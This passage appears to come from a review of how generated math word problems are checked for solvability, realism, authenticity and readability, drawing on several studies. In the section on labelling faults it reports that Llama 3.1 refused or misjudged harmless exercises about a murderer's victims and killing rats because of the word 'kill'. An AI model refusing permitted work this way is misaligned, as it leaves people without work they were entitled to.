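All of these methods can approve an exercise whose answer is computable but absurd. If Stephen has 5 apples and gives 10 to Mike, a solver can subtract and get −5, and a careless answer key may contain the same result. *OLGA* (Kumar and Kumar, 2022) checks such cases with explicit rules for transfer problems, in which people give objects to each other.

One checker for word problems about transfers first sorts a problem's sentences into four types: what people have before the transfer, the transfer itself, what they have afterwards, and the question. A language model then picks out the people, objects and quantities, and the program stores them as a formal record. The program applies rules to this record to check that the giver has at least as many objects as they give away, and that the sentences before the question contain enough information to answer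 it.

The generator was an older type of neural network, and only about 36 percent of its problems were consistent. About 40 percent of the rest had small errors, such as a wrong name or object, that the program could repair using the same formal description. That makes roughly 62 percent usable, and the program discards the others.

The result is easy to inspect because every rejection traces back to a rule. But the rules cover only transfers, so problems about speed or area would need their own rules. An error in reading the sentences also puts false facts into the record. And a rule can be too strict, because Stephen could have bought more apples before he met Mike.

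Two later examples from Kumar and Kumar's *Generating and Solving Complex Transfer Type Arithmetic Word Problems* show how rules and solvers can each catch what the other misses. Kumar and Kumar tested 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Gemini on problems with several transfers. In one example, Jill and Jane give Tim seashells three times, Jill takes some from him once, and the question is how many more seashells Tim has than Jane. The correct answer is 71, but Gemini answered 14 and ChatGPT answered 21, so a validator based on either would have rejected a sound exercise.

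In the other problem, John starts with 10 bikes, and the text states twice that he gave 2 bikes to Jane. The answer key gives 6, counting two separate gifts. Both models answered 8, which is right if the second sentence repeats the first. Kumar and Kumar count this as a failure of the models, but a child could easily read the problem the same way. It satisfies every transfer rule but is still ambiguous.

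### When information is missing

Another invented exercise shows how missing information can get past several checks at once: "A camp cook buys 4 cartons of eggs and uses 30 eggs for breakfast. How many eggs are left?" The answer key gives 18, which is correct only if each carton holds 12 eggs. The text never states the carton size, and stores also sell cartons of 6, 10 and 18.

A blind solver will probably assume the missing number is 12 without saying so, get 48 − 30 = 18 and match the key. Five solvers will probably do the same, so their agreement adds no evidence that the exercise is correct. If the model translates the text into 4 × 12 − 30, running the code also gives 18, because the translation contains the same assumption.

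Either of two changes exposes the missing number. The validator can allow only numbers that appear in the text, which leaves 4c − 30 with c unknown and no single answer. Alternatively, the program can compare the text with the generator's expression and detect that 12 is missing from the story. If the exercise were about boxes of muffins, some solvers might assume 6 and others 12, and their different answers would reveal the problem without an extra rule.

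*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review that also tested five models, found a related weakness. The models did exceptionally well on standard problems, which only require arithmetic on the given numbers, and mostly solved problems that need some knowledge of the world. They did worse on odd or nonsensical problems that seem to contain all the necessary information, often using the numbers without checking whether the question made sense. An example would be asking how long 40 singers need to perform a song that 20 singers perform in 4 minutes.

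The validator should also be able to give no answer. In McGee and colleagues' study, GPT-5 reached no conclusion on 14 of the 73 questions, which was often the right response to an unreadable image or a missing earlier result. Grok 4.3 gave a definite answer to every question and had the highest accuracy of all 15 models. The study reasonably scored "no conclusion" as wrong because it was measuring exam performance. A solvability validator, however, needs to flag questions that can't be answered, so the model with the best exam score may be a poor choice for it. The study also shows a risk in splitting multi-part exercises into single questions, as some platforms do, because a part that relies on an earlier result can't be solved by itself.

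### Asking a model to label the fault

A validator can also check a problem against a list of possible faults without solving it. *Automatically Identifying Errors in Primary Level Math Word Problems* (Mai, 2025), a research report at Massey University in New Zealand, tested this with four open models and the same twelve error types as MathWiz. The training collection had 5,098 generated problems for grades 1 to 6, but the test set had only 16. In one test problem, someone takes 2 marbles from a bag of 10 and adds "some more", so the number left can't be determined.

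The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, scored best without examples or further training, at 90 percent. The score evidently counts individual labels, since 90 percent of 16 problems is not a whole number. Problems in the larger collection had an average of 2.47 faults out of twelve possible, so a model that always answered "no fault" there would get about 79 percent of the labels right, which makes the 90 percent less impressive than it sounds. A single score for all twelve labels also doesn't show how often the models caught the unsolvable problems.

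The failures are more informative than the scores:

- DeepSeek-Math, a model specialized in mathematics, scored 13.3 percent without examples, mostly because it gave no usable verdict. It tended to solve the problem instead of judging it. With three examples it reached 86.7 percent.
- Llama 3.1 refused or misjudged a problem about a murderer's victims with every prompt, and one about killing rats almost every time. The word "kill" triggered its safety training. A platform has to treat a refusal as a failure of the check, since it says nothing about the exercise.
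- Mixtral, the largest model, correctly marked a problem about the area of a garden as complete, then explained that its question was missing.

Mai tried to fix such contradictions with a program that changed the verdict whenever it conflicted with the explanation. On the garden problem, the program would have changed a right verdict to a wrong one. After training, accuracy was 70.6 percent with the longer prompt and this program, against 90.6 percent with the simple prompt. Mai attributes the lower accuracy to the added complexity, but the complex version was also trained for three passes over the data instead of one. Before training, the gap was only 86.3 to 83.8 percent, which is too small to mean much on 16 problems.

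### Exercises with diagrams

A diagram can contradict a correct text. If the text gives a right triangle legs of 3 and 4 cm and the picture labels them 3 and 5, the student has two problems with different answers. MAGMA-Edu avoids asking a model to paint the picture directly. A model writes a detailed description of the diagram, another turns the description into drawing code, and the computer runs the code. Three checks follow:

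1. **Code:** the script must run without errors and produce an image.
2. **Match between code and text:** a model compares the script with the description to see whether every point, line, angle and required number is there and in the right position.
3. **Picture:** a model that can read images compares the finished diagram with the description. This can reveal faults that are hard to see in the code, such as labels that overlap.

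If a check fails, a refinement agent revises the code. *VISTA*, by Lee, Park and Park (2025), similarly uses separate agents for numeric calculation, geometry validation and drawing.

Wu and colleagues tested their system on 390 exercises in secondary-school geometry and functions. When GPT-4o produced text and picture directly, 13.2 percent passed all three checks. With the full system, 85.2 percent passed, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 99.1 percent did. Code is clearly a better way to draw a triangle than direct image generation. However, the scores probably overstate the exercises' quality, because they use the same three checks that guide the revisions.

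The checks are also lenient. The validator is instructed to pass partially correct diagrams and to ignore missing right-angle marks. In a problem that begins "in the triangle shown", that mark may be the only sign that the Pythagorean theorem applies.

The diagram in a sample exercise from the same work shows the answers, a fault that none of the three checks covers. The exercise gives one angle of 30 degrees and asks for two others, but the drawing code labels those two "60 degrees" and "150 degrees". The exercise can still pass, because the code can run and the labels are mathematically correct and agree with the text, yet the student only has to read the picture. A fourth check could compare the numbers in the diagram with the answer key and reject any that the student is supposed to find.

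An exercise can have a consistent diagram and still have a wrong answer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 99.1 percent of the diagrams passed but only 94.3 percent of the final answers were correct, so at least one exercise in 21 had a diagram that passed and a wrong answer.

### Errors that remain with 2026 models

Plain mathematical errors are now rare in elementary and middle-school word problems. In the 600-problem experiment, few of GPT-5.2's first drafts failed the solvability check. The true failure rate is probably somewhat higher, because a validator that fills in an unstated number, such as a dozen in the egg problem, will not count that problem as a failure.

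Most of the remaining errors come from a mismatch between the words and the mathematics. Ikram and colleagues found that solvability problems made up the largest share of failures in units on proportional relationships and percentages, on arithmetic with rational numbers, and on probability and sampling. This is plausible, because a percentage problem must make clear what it is a percentage of, negative numbers rarely fit a shopping story, and a probability question often depends on an unstated assumption that every outcome is equally likely. Among topics, the share was largest for Roblox, fast food and Josh Allen, an American football quarterback.

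Errors are more likely in geometry with diagrams and in conceptual statistics. The models McGee and colleagues tested, most of which answered before mid-May 2026, still missed at least a fifth of the statistics questions, although unreadable images and missing earlier results account for some of those misses. For a bank of such questions, the safeguard that takes the least work is probably the method that found the two wrong keys, in which several models answer each question and a person reads the few where almost all the models disagree with the key.

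## Checking that the story is realistic and relatable

An exercise can have a correct answer key and still tell a story that makes no sense. "Six friends each buy a $15 bottle of water at a school game. How much do they spend?" has only one answer, $90, so a check that compares solvers' answers with the key won't catch the unrealistic price.

Ikram and colleagues give this job to their realism validator, which judges whether the story could happen, and their authenticity validator, which judges whether students can relate to it. An exercise can pass one check and fail the other, as four stories for 6 × 15 show:

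| Story | Realistic | Authentic |
|---|---|---|
| Six friends each put $15 toward a birthday present | Yes | Yes |
| A landlord buys six curtain rods at $15 each | Yes | No |
| Six friends each buy a $15 bottle of water | No | Yes |
| A landlord rents out six apartments at $15 a month each | No | No |

Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, recorded seven teachers as they used ChatGPT to personalize seventh-grade problems. One draft was about buying curtain rods, so the teacher asked for items that seventh graders would buy, and ChatGPT switched to posters.

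An authentic story draws on what students know from experience, not just on a name they recognize. A student who watches her Instagram follower count go up and down can use that experience in a problem about followers, but not in one about Instagram's revenue. Walkington and colleagues use the term "depth" for this connection to students' experience.

Someone can look up the answers to most questions about a story's realism, but its authenticity depends on the reader, because two students in the same class may spend their free time quite differently.

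### Why the story matters for learning

Researchers studied how children treat the stories in word problems long before language models wrote any. In a French study from 1980, first and second graders read that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and had to give the captain's age. According to *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, 78 percent answered with a calculation, such as 26 + 10 = 36.

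Older children do something similar with problems that make sense. De Corte, Verschaffel and Greer, in *Connecting Mathematics Problem Solving to the Real World*, review a 1994 study in which 10- and 11-year-olds in Flanders answered ten such problems. In one, Bruce lives 17 kilometers from school and Alice lives 8, and the question is how far apart they live. Adding gives 25 and subtracting gives 9, but the distance could be anything in between, depending on where the homes are. Only 17 percent of the pupils' responses to the ten problems took the real situation into account.

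Studies in Germany, Japan, Switzerland and Venezuela found the same habit. Warning pupils that some problems might be unsolvable helped only a little. The pupils often had the necessary knowledge but thought it didn't belong in the lesson. One 13-year-old told an interviewer, "Math isn't about things like that."

A more lifelike task can lead children to give more realistic answers. De Corte and colleagues describe an experiment with a problem in which the number of buses has to be rounded up. On a written test, 2 of 20 children gave a realistic answer. When the children had to order minivans by telephone, 16 of 20 did.

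A generator can't supply real props such as a telephone, but it can reword a problem, which also helps pupils give realistic answers. Palm (2007), in *Impact of authenticity on sense making in word problem solving*, gave 161 Swedish fifth graders one of two versions of the same test. One version used short, standard problems. The other gave pupils a role in each story and a reason to want the answer. For example, a problem about buses became an order form to fill in for a bus company. Pupils' answers fit the situation 51 percent of the time with the fuller stories and 33 percent with the standard problems.

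The effect varied by problem. In one, pupils had to work out how many 1-meter planks someone can saw from four planks of 2.5 meters. The answer is 8, because each plank leaves a half-meter piece, but many pupils divided the total of 10 meters by 1. The fuller story raised the share of realistic answers from 30 to 58 percent. In another problem, a runner's best time for 100 meters was 10 seconds, and pupils had to give his time over 10,000 meters. Multiplying gives 1,000 seconds, which is under 17 minutes, while the world record is over 26 minutes. No pupil gave a realistic answer to the standard version, and 22 percent did with the fuller one. One pupil who had multiplied explained that "they want to know if I can calculate 10×100".

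Palm's study is good evidence that the wording of a story affects how seriously children take it, but weaker evidence that a realism validator would help. Palm changed several things at once, including the purpose, the phrasing of the question and the amount of detail, and calls them all "authenticity". The test also measured whether answers fit the situation, not whether pupils learned more mathematics.

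A couple of pupils told Palm that their textbooks had instructed them to assume a runner could keep a 100-meter pace over 10,000 meters, and some of the teachers had seen such tasks too. De Corte and colleagues suspect that years of stereotyped problems teach children to ignore reality, though they say direct evidence is scarce. If they are right, a platform that supplies thousands of exercises with $15 bottles of water would strengthen the habit of ignoring reality.

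### What a realism validator needs to know

A model can solve a word problem without judging whether its story is realistic. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* reports that OpenAI's o3 calculated how much Lewis saves over a harvest season of 1,181 weeks, more than 22 years, and gave the total without comment. GPT-4.1 worked out that Jill had −3 peaches, called this "unusual", and carried on. That model, at least, evidently knew enough to object, but the models' task was to solve the problems. The review suggests that prompting models to check the real-world side, as a realism validator does, would very likely help, although it did not test this.

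Its instructions have to cover several sorts of knowledge:

- **Prices and sizes.** A bottle of water doesn't cost $100, and the center circle of a basketball court doesn't have a radius of 7 inches.
- **Rates.** One student objected that making 8 sushi rolls a minute is "kinda absurd".
- **Rules.** Another student pointed out that the game in a problem charges no tax on items.
- **Whole numbers.** One of the teachers had to tell ChatGPT that nobody can have half a coin.

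Realistic numbers in an exercise can imply an unrealistic one. In "A cyclist rides 45 kilometers in 30 minutes", both numbers are ordinary, but the speed is 90 kilometers an hour. A validator should therefore list every quantity, including rates and the final answer, and state a normal range for each before it gives a verdict. The system can give this validator the final answer, which the solvability validator has already worked out.

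A validator that rejects every fractional person or bus would discard good exercises on rounding and averages. For example, a division can give 7.5 buses as a step toward the answer 8, and a town can average 2.4 children per family even though no family can have 2.4 children.

Validators can also wrongly reject exercises because they involve fantasy. In one problem from a widely used test set, there are 27 unicorns left in the world, and students must work out how many of the Scottish ones are female. The problem is unrealistic, but it would mislead few children, and Mario Kart is just as fictional. Ikram and colleagues' definition handles this sensibly because it requires details to be plausible *within the topic*. This allows a kart that throws turtle shells but probably not a race of 6.5 laps.

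### Why some topics and units fail more often

In the 600-problem experiment, realism failures were most common in the units on measuring circles, proportional relationships and arithmetic with rational numbers, which include fractions, decimals and negative numbers. Personalization usually keeps the original numbers but changes what they measure. This could explain the failures in all three units, because each unit limits what the numbers can measure in a different way.

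The story for a circle problem has to contain a round object of the right size. The pizza slice's 7-inch radius matches none of the circles a basketball player would think of first. The ball has a radius of a little under 5 inches, the rim 9 inches and the center circle 6 feet.

In a proportional relationship, each number can be realistic while the rate is not. Suppose a plane flies 1,500 miles in 3 hours and the generator turns it into a car. Either number could suit a road trip, but the car is travelling at 500 miles an hour. Dividing both numbers by ten leaves the speed the same, so the rate itself has to change. The rate is often what the student has to find, in which case the answer key changes too. A teacher in the ChatGPT study ran into this problem when a plane became a car and asked, "Can we make the driver obey the speed limit?"

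Sports stories are also hard to make realistic because few things in sports happen at a constant rate. If a basketball team scores 12 points in the first 5 minutes, the proportional answer for a 48-minute game is 115.2 points. Stories for rational number exercises can be unrealistic for a simpler reason, because runs, coins and laps don't come in tenths or go below zero.

The high rankings of baseball and Mario Kart for realism failures are harder to explain. The drafts on these topics may have been worse, but the validator may also have caught more errors because both topics have fixed rules and familiar statistics, which make a wrong number easy to recognize. A validator with little knowledge of a topic will miss more faults, so the topic will look safer than it is.

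Twitter and TikTok ranked high for authenticity failures instead. Realistic numbers are easy to find for social media, since a video can have nine views or nine million. But students watch and post videos without calculating much, so stories that need a calculation tend to be about advertising revenue or posting schedules. Some seventh graders are also 12, which is below the minimum age of 13 for ordinary TikTok and Twitter accounts. Ikram and colleagues conclude that matching the topic on the surface does not make a story relatable.

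The units with the most authenticity failures were a final review unit, one on angles, triangles and prisms, and one on probability and sampling. These units have little in common, which Ikram and colleagues take as a sign that the problem is widespread. The experiment did not test any of these explanations.

A collection of physics problems supports the idea that the setting and the inherited numbers cause most realism faults. *When AI Evaluates Its Own Work* (Geisler and Kortemeyer, 2026) examined 543 problems that a chatbot at ETH Zurich wrote for students preparing for an exam. Only one had unrealistic data, a freight train with a mass of 5,000 kilograms, about the mass of a small truck.

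Most of the problems were about circuit elements or blocks on slopes. A block can have almost any mass and a resistor almost any resistance, so few values would be unrealistic. The chatbot also wrote its problems from scratch, so it could choose numbers to fit the situation, whereas a personalized exercise starts with the numbers in the original. The comparison can't separate these two explanations, and the physics students were also older and studied different topics.

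Geisler and Kortemeyer argue that realistic values teach students to notice when an answer is impossible, such as a car travelling at 800 meters per second. Abstract problems avoid unrealistic values, but they don't teach this skill, because students can't tell whether an answer about an unnamed block is absurd.

### The pitcher who threw 7.1 innings

One of the first drafts that Ikram and colleagues examined was about a baseball pitcher named Jordan, who throws 7.1 innings in one game and 3.4 in the next. The validators rejected it on both realism and authenticity, but a majority of the three human raters, who had college-level mathematics backgrounds, passed it.

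The validators were right. The batting side gets three outs per inning, and Major League Baseball's definition, *Innings Pitched (IP)*, counts each out as one-third of an inning, so a pitcher can throw 7⅓ or 7⅔ innings but not 3.4. Ikram and colleagues think the raters probably did not know the sport.

Treating innings as decimals can also make the answer key wrong. Baseball statistics often show 7⅓ innings as 7.1 and 7⅔ as 7.2, so a fan would accept the 7.1 and notice a problem only with the 3.4. If the draft had used 3.2 instead and asked for the total, a fan would add 7⅓ and 3⅔ and answer 11 innings. A key based on ordinary decimal addition would be 10.3, so the platform would mark the fan's answer wrong. A blind solver that also treats the numbers as decimals would confirm that key.

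Comparing the validator with the raters' majority verdict counts this correct rejection as a mistake. But a validator could just as confidently cite a rule that does not exist, and raters who don't know the sport could not tell the difference. Requiring the validator to state the rule or fact behind each rejection lets a person or another program look it up.

### Looking up facts, changing the numbers or dropping the topic

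In the ChatGPT study, teachers used 45 of their 415 follow-up prompts to ask for ideas or facts, such as the average price of sneakers at Foot Locker or the cost of YouTube Premium. A validator with a search tool could look these up too, which would help most with prices and game rules, since these change after a model's training ends. Searching for every exercise would be slow. If a platform offers a fixed list of topics, like the 20 in Ikram and colleagues' study, it could instead prepare one sheet of typical sizes, prices and rules per topic and give it to both the generator and the validator. The generator would then be less likely to get these details wrong.

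Facts about the topic don't help if the original numbers don't fit anything in it. The tool that Walkington and colleagues built for teachers therefore lets teachers choose whether to keep or change the numbers. Changing them means recalculating the answer key, the worked solution and any distractors. It can also change the skill being practiced. A circle with a radius of 6 feet uses the same formula as one with a radius of 7 inches, but replacing 7.1 innings with 7⅓ turns decimal addition into fraction addition.

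It is often easier to keep the numbers and change what they measure. Jordan could run 7.1 miles in one week of baseball training and 3.4 miles in the next, for a total of 10.5 miles. The exercise still uses decimals, the answer key is easy to check, and the story is still about baseball.

Some combinations of topic and mathematics don't work. For example, Ikram and colleagues personalized the bare calculation (−7) · (−1.1) to the topic of Led Zeppelin. Pooled feedback produced a fan who writes down the two numbers and multiplies them, which is possible but pointless. The version with a planner had the fan buy seven stickers at $1.10 each, which is believable but has no negative numbers. The sequential version used a trivia game with a score change of (−7) · (−1.1), although losing 1.1 points in each of 7 rounds would be 7 · (−1.1).

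Multiplying two negative numbers can fit a natural story. If the water in a tank falls by 1.1 centimeters a minute, then seven minutes ago it was 7.7 centimeters higher. But that story has nothing to do with Led Zeppelin, and forcing the band into it would add no meaning. The system could offer the student a story about another of her interests, or give her the original calculation.

Dropping the topic probably does little harm in such cases. In the ChatGPT study, Walkington and colleagues cite one experiment in which shallow personalization raised students' interest but not their performance or learning, and another in which it had no effect, though they note that results vary. They also suggest that when a teacher keeps prompting, future tools could point out that some problems don't suit personalization. The teachers in their study spent about four minutes on each problem, so an early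 warning would also save them time.

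## Checking that the text is readable for the grade

Realistic detail adds words that a student has to read before she can start on the mathematics. Ikram and colleagues' readability validator relies on the Flesch–Kincaid grade, so its results depend on what that formula can measure.

### The Flesch–Kincaid formula on a short problem

The formula comes from a 1975 US Navy report on texts for enlisted personnel. It estimates a school grade from two averages, words per sentence and syllables per word:

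```
grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59
```

Here is the pizza problem, slightly reworded, followed by its basketball version:

- **Before:** "The distance from the tip of a pizza slice to its crust is 7 inches. Find the diameter and the circumference."
- **After:** "A basketball court has a center circle painted on its floor. The distance from the center dot to the painted line is 7 feet. Find the diameter and the circumference."

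| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 21 | 30 |
| Sentences | 2 | 3 |
| Syllables (reading "7" as "seven") | 31 | 45 |
| Words per sentence | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| Syllables per word | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| Grade | 5.9 | 6.0 |

The pizza version scores 4.10 + 17.42 − 15.59 = 5.9, roughly the end of fifth grade. The basketball version is 43 percent longer but scores almost the same, because the formula uses only averages, not total length. A slow reader would still notice the nine extra words.

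### What the formula misses in mathematics

The words "diameter" and "circumference" account for eight of the pizza problem's 31 syllables. Replacing them with "width" and "edge" would lower the score from 5.9 to 2.6. But a unit on measuring circles is partly meant to teach those terms, so a refinement agent that aimed for a low score would remove the vocabulary the class is supposed to practise.

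One syllable can noticeably change the score of a text this short. Writing "7 in." instead of "7 inches" lowers the pizza score to 5.4, and a program that also counts "7" as one syllable instead of two gives 4.8. In a 200-word passage, one syllable changes the score by only about 0.06.

Symbols are a worse problem because the readability formula cannot handle them. Ikram and colleagues' original problem "Find the product. (−7) · (−1.1)" has three words and scores 1.3, a first-grade reading level for a middle school topic. The version in which a Led Zeppelin fan writes down the two numbers and multiplies them scores 4.2, even if the program skips the numerals. The mathematics is the same and no word is hard, but a validator that compares the new text with the original measures an increase of about three grades. This probably explains some of the readability problems in the unit on expressions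 and equations. Ikram and colleagues suggest loosening the readability limit when the original is a bare calculation.

The formula rates some names as harder than they are and others as easier. It treats "Zeppelin" as a hard word because it has three syllables, even if the student picked the band herself, and "Led" as an easy one, although a child who has never heard of the band may take it for a verb. Among the failed drafts in the 600-problem experiment, readability faults were most common for Arctic Monkeys (a rock band), the New York Knicks and the Boston Red Sox. The experiment doesn't show whether the names caused these faults.

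The formula's score also doesn't depend on the order in which quantities appear. "Sam had 9 cards at the start. He gave away 4 cards" and "Sam gave away 4 cards. He had 9 cards at the start" get the same score because they use the same words. But in the second version, the child has to remember the 4 until the starting number appears. Walkington and colleagues point out that complex language uses up the limited working memory that students need to picture the situation.

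### Which problems give weaker readers trouble

Researchers tested more directly what makes a word problem hard to read, using records from MATHia, a mathematics tutoring program that hundreds of thousands of US students use each year. The records covered 297,072 middle and high school students in the 2023–24 school year. The researchers predicted students' reading ability from how they handled an introductory lesson with no mathematics in it, and classed the bottom quarter of each grade as weaker readers. Weaker readers make more errors on everything, so the researchers flagged a problem only if the gap in errors between the two groups was significantly larger than usual for the skills involved. They flagged 4,446 of the 9,421 problems.

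They then tried to predict the flags from 28 features of the text. Given one flagged and one unflagged problem, their best model would rank the flagged one as riskier about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The strongest predictor was the lesson a problem belonged to, followed by the number of words, how distinctive the language was compared with other mathematics problems, the variety of the vocabulary, and the share of dependent clauses (parts of a sentence, such as "because she missed a shot", that can't stand alone). Problems with very low or very high vocabulary variety tended to be flagged more often.

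The traditional formulas contributed little. Flesch Reading Ease, which uses the same two averages as Flesch–Kincaid, ranked second to last in importance and averaged 82 for both flagged and unflagged problems. Ikram and colleagues cite this analysis as the method behind their readability check, but the check uses the Flesch–Kincaid grade.

A simple word limit would not work either. The flagged problems were shorter on average, 70 words against 82, and longer problems were more likely to be flagged only after controlling for the lesson and the other features. A validator should therefore probably compare a problem's length with the length of its original or of other problems in the lesson. The analysis is also correlational, so cutting words may help less than it suggests. Earlier attempts to make word problems easier to read improved results in some cases and did almost nothing in others.

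*How Readability Factors Are Differentially Associated with Performance*, a 2018 analysis of large US and international tests, also found that features that make a problem harder to process hurt struggling students more. In algebra problems, performance drops sharply once the text runs past four sentences. This is a problem for anyone who relies on Flesch–Kincaid, because the easiest way to lower the score is to split long sentences into several short ones.

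### Formulas, composites and model judges

One response to the weaknesses of a single formula is to average several. *EDUMATH* (Christ, Molitz and colleagues, 2025), a project that generates word problems for grades 3 to 5, averages eight measures: five classic formulas, including Flesch–Kincaid, and three newer indices. It first rescales each measure so that the easiest text scores 0 and the hardest scores 1, reversing the two on which a high number means easy.

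The composite is less likely to be skewed by one formula's quirks, but it is hard to use as a pass mark because a text's score depends on the other texts in the collection. Suppose the texts range from grade 0 to grade 12 on one formula. A grade 6 text then scores 0.5, but adding a single grade 18 text lowers that score to 0.33. Average scores also differ little between collections. Across eight collections of school problems, the averages ran from 0.356 to 0.384, while individual problems within each collection typically varied by about 0.18. The composite can show that generated problems resemble existing ones overall, which is what Christ and colleagues use it for, but a platform can't use it to decide whether one exercise suits third grade.

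*Classroom AI* (Oh, Whang and colleagues, 2026) assigns a text to a grade band by combining seven readability formulas in a vote. The formulas fall into three groups: those that check words against a list of familiar ones, those that average word and sentence length, and those that count words with many syllables. Each group has one vote. Two matching votes decide the band, and if all three differ, the middle one is used. When formulas within a group disagree, the group's vote is the lowest grade among them. This last rule is wrong for a validator, because it labels doubtful texts as suitable for younger children.

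Oh and colleagues also acknowledge that simple wording doesn't make an idea simple. One rater praised the clarity of an explanation, written for early elementary students, of part of a computer network, but gave it the lowest mark for comprehensibility because children that age would struggle with the concept itself.

A model asked to judge the grade can, in principle, notice hard concepts, confusing order and missing background knowledge. Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, tested five open models on three English collections and one of Slovenian textbooks. They measured how well the model's ranking of texts matched the official levels, where 1 means the same order. The best setup, a small reasoning model with one example text per level, compares with the best formula for each collection as follows:

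| Collection | Model | Best formula |
|---|---|---|
| Newsela (news articles rewritten for different grades) | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| OneStopEnglish (texts for English learners) | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Slovenian school textbooks | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| WeeBit (texts for ages 7 to 16) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The formulas' best result, on Newsela, overstates how well they work, because Newsela's editors simplify articles largely by shortening sentences, and average sentence length captures almost all of that change. Thieffry and Martinc also cite a larger 2026 comparison by Grossman and Chen, in which models beat the best formula on only six of fourteen collections.

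Two other findings matter more for a validator than the averages. Models did worse when the prompt left out the definition of each level, so "Is this right for grade 5?" is a poor instruction. Verdicts also changed when the same model judged the same 567 texts twice, with different hardware and text-length settings. They changed on 11 percent of the texts when the prompt had no examples and on 23 percent when it had one example per level, so the same exercise could fail one check and pass the next. None of the collections consisted of word problems, and even the one with the shortest texts had a median length of 873 characters, several times that of a typical word problem.

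Formulas and models can also work together. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) reports earlier research in which combining formulas with yes/no questions to a model matched human judgments better than either did alone. Learning Commons' *Grade Level Appropriateness*, a published model judge for school texts, combines the two by giving the model a first range from a Flesch–Kincaid score. The model then considers the text's vocabulary, structure, purpose and assumed knowledge, along with what students of that grade would already know. It gives a grade band and a lower band that could manage the text with help, and describes that help, such as teaching a word in advance. That would suit "circumference" well, but Learning Commons designed the judge for informational text, so a platform would need to test it on word problems first.

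### Why the personalized problems scored two grades higher

In Walkington and colleagues' classroom study, a reading-level validator checked every problem, and the average Flesch–Kincaid grade still rose by more than two. They compared 32 original problems from a seventh-grade curriculum with the 156 personalized versions that students received:

| Average | Original | Personalized |
|---|---|---|
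| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 4.38 | 6.62 |
| Word count | 48.25 | 49.85 |
| Word concreteness | 404.67 | 401.35 |
| Second-person pronouns | 6.06 | 6.27 |

Since the word count barely changed, the words or the sentences must have become longer. In a 50-word problem, nine or ten extra syllables would be enough, as would sentences about six words longer. Walkington and colleagues suggest that the model may have raised the level because it had been told that the students were in grade 7.

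If so, the validator worked as intended, but its target was questionable. The curriculum's own problems were nearly three grades below the students' level, so text that matches the students' grade is harder to read than the original. Christ and colleagues argue that lower reading levels are preferable in word problems, since hard text can hurt performance, especially for students who already struggle with mathematics. Some problems were also much harder to read than the average of 6.62. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2.25 grades, so if they were normally distributed, about one problem in six scored close to grade 9 or above.

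Readability did not seem to trouble the students and teachers much. Only 7 of the teachers' 179 edits concerned it, such as "make this less wordy", and only 8 of 422 student responses mentioned it. But struggling readers may be the least likely to write a comment explaining what confused them. When an exercise is personalized, the reading level of the original is the safer target, except for bare calculations.

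### How well models hit a requested level

Naming a grade in the prompt doesn't reliably produce text at that level. Education Week (2026) describes a 2025 study in which ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and other tools wrote passages for grades 3 and 9, and the results were several grades too hard at both levels. Oh and colleagues found the same tendency and reduced it by training a separate model for each of six grade bands. This raised the share of answers at the right level by about 36 percentage points compared with prompting.

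*How we evaluate and improve grade-level alignment in MagicSchool* (Rohlfs and O'Keefe, 2026) reports how well a company's AI tools for teachers match texts to grade level. An outside test of one tool found that 66 of 100 third-grade texts were on level. The share was 87 percent in social studies but only 35 percent in science, which the company attributes to specialized vocabulary, a difficulty that mathematics shares. In the company's own larger retest, its other student-facing tools produced on-level texts 70 to 100 percent of the time, and the texts that missed were usually one grade band too high.

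MagicSchool responded by giving its models target sentence lengths, such as 18 to 20 words for grades 6 to 8. Those lengths may suit a history passage, but a generator that used them for word problems would make the problems much harder to read than the originals. At 1.3 syllables per word, a 19-word sentence scores about 7.2, while the curriculum's average of 4.38 corresponds to sentences of about 12 words.

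Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, used formulas instead of the model to decide whether a text fit its level. They defined five levels, from grades 6–8 up to grades 14–20, by the average of four formulas. With a single prompt, three commercial models produced text at the requested level in only 21 to 32 percent of cases. The texts were too easy at the two lowest levels and far too hard at the others. This is consistent with the third-grade results, since a text at grade 4 or 5 is too easy for middle school and still too hard for grade 3.

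In Zhou and colleagues' loop, a program measures the text, a model changes individual words or sentences, and the program accepts each edit only if the score moves toward the target band and the content check passes. The text reached the band in 92.5 to 98.8 percent of runs, with fewer than two rounds of edits on average. The loop edited existing passages, so its results aren't exactly comparable with those for newly written ones, but the starting point alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Zhou and colleagues warn that the loop edits the text until it meets the same measure that defines success, so the result doesn't prove that a child would find the text easier.

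### When one fix spoils another

Their content check can miss damage that simplifying does to an exercise. It adds up the shares of the original's names, numbers and keywords that survive, weighted 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and generally requires a total of at least 0.72. If a word problem has four numbers and an edit drops only one of them, the total is still 0.91, so the edit passes, although the problem may now be unsolvable. A check for exercises therefore has to require that every number the solution needs survives.

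Simplifying an exercise can change its answer even when the numbers stay the same. For example, an exercise might describe a bag with 5 red and 3 blue marbles and say, "Kim takes out one marble, puts it back, and then takes out another." The chance that both are red is 25/64. A refinement agent might shorten the sentence to "Kim takes out two marbles", which is easier to read, but the chance is now 5/14 and the answer key is wrong. A final solvability check would catch this.

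Adding detail has the opposite drawback because it gives the student more to read. Even the "light authenticity detail without adding complexity" requested in the plan for repairing the basketball problem would lengthen the text. Still, ten responses in the classroom study asked for longer or more detailed stories, while eight complained about readability. One student thought "more storytelling" would encourage people to work on the problem. Palm's Swedish fifth graders also gave more realistic answers when the stories were fuller. Longer stories may therefore help students who read well and hurt those who don't, even in the same class.

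A newer version of Walkington and colleagues' system lets teachers adjust each validator's weight, so a teacher who isn't worried about reading level can turn down the readability validator. The setting would be more useful if teachers could adjust it for each student, since turning it down for a whole class also reduces the protection for its weakest readers.

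## Checking that the exercise teaches the intended skill

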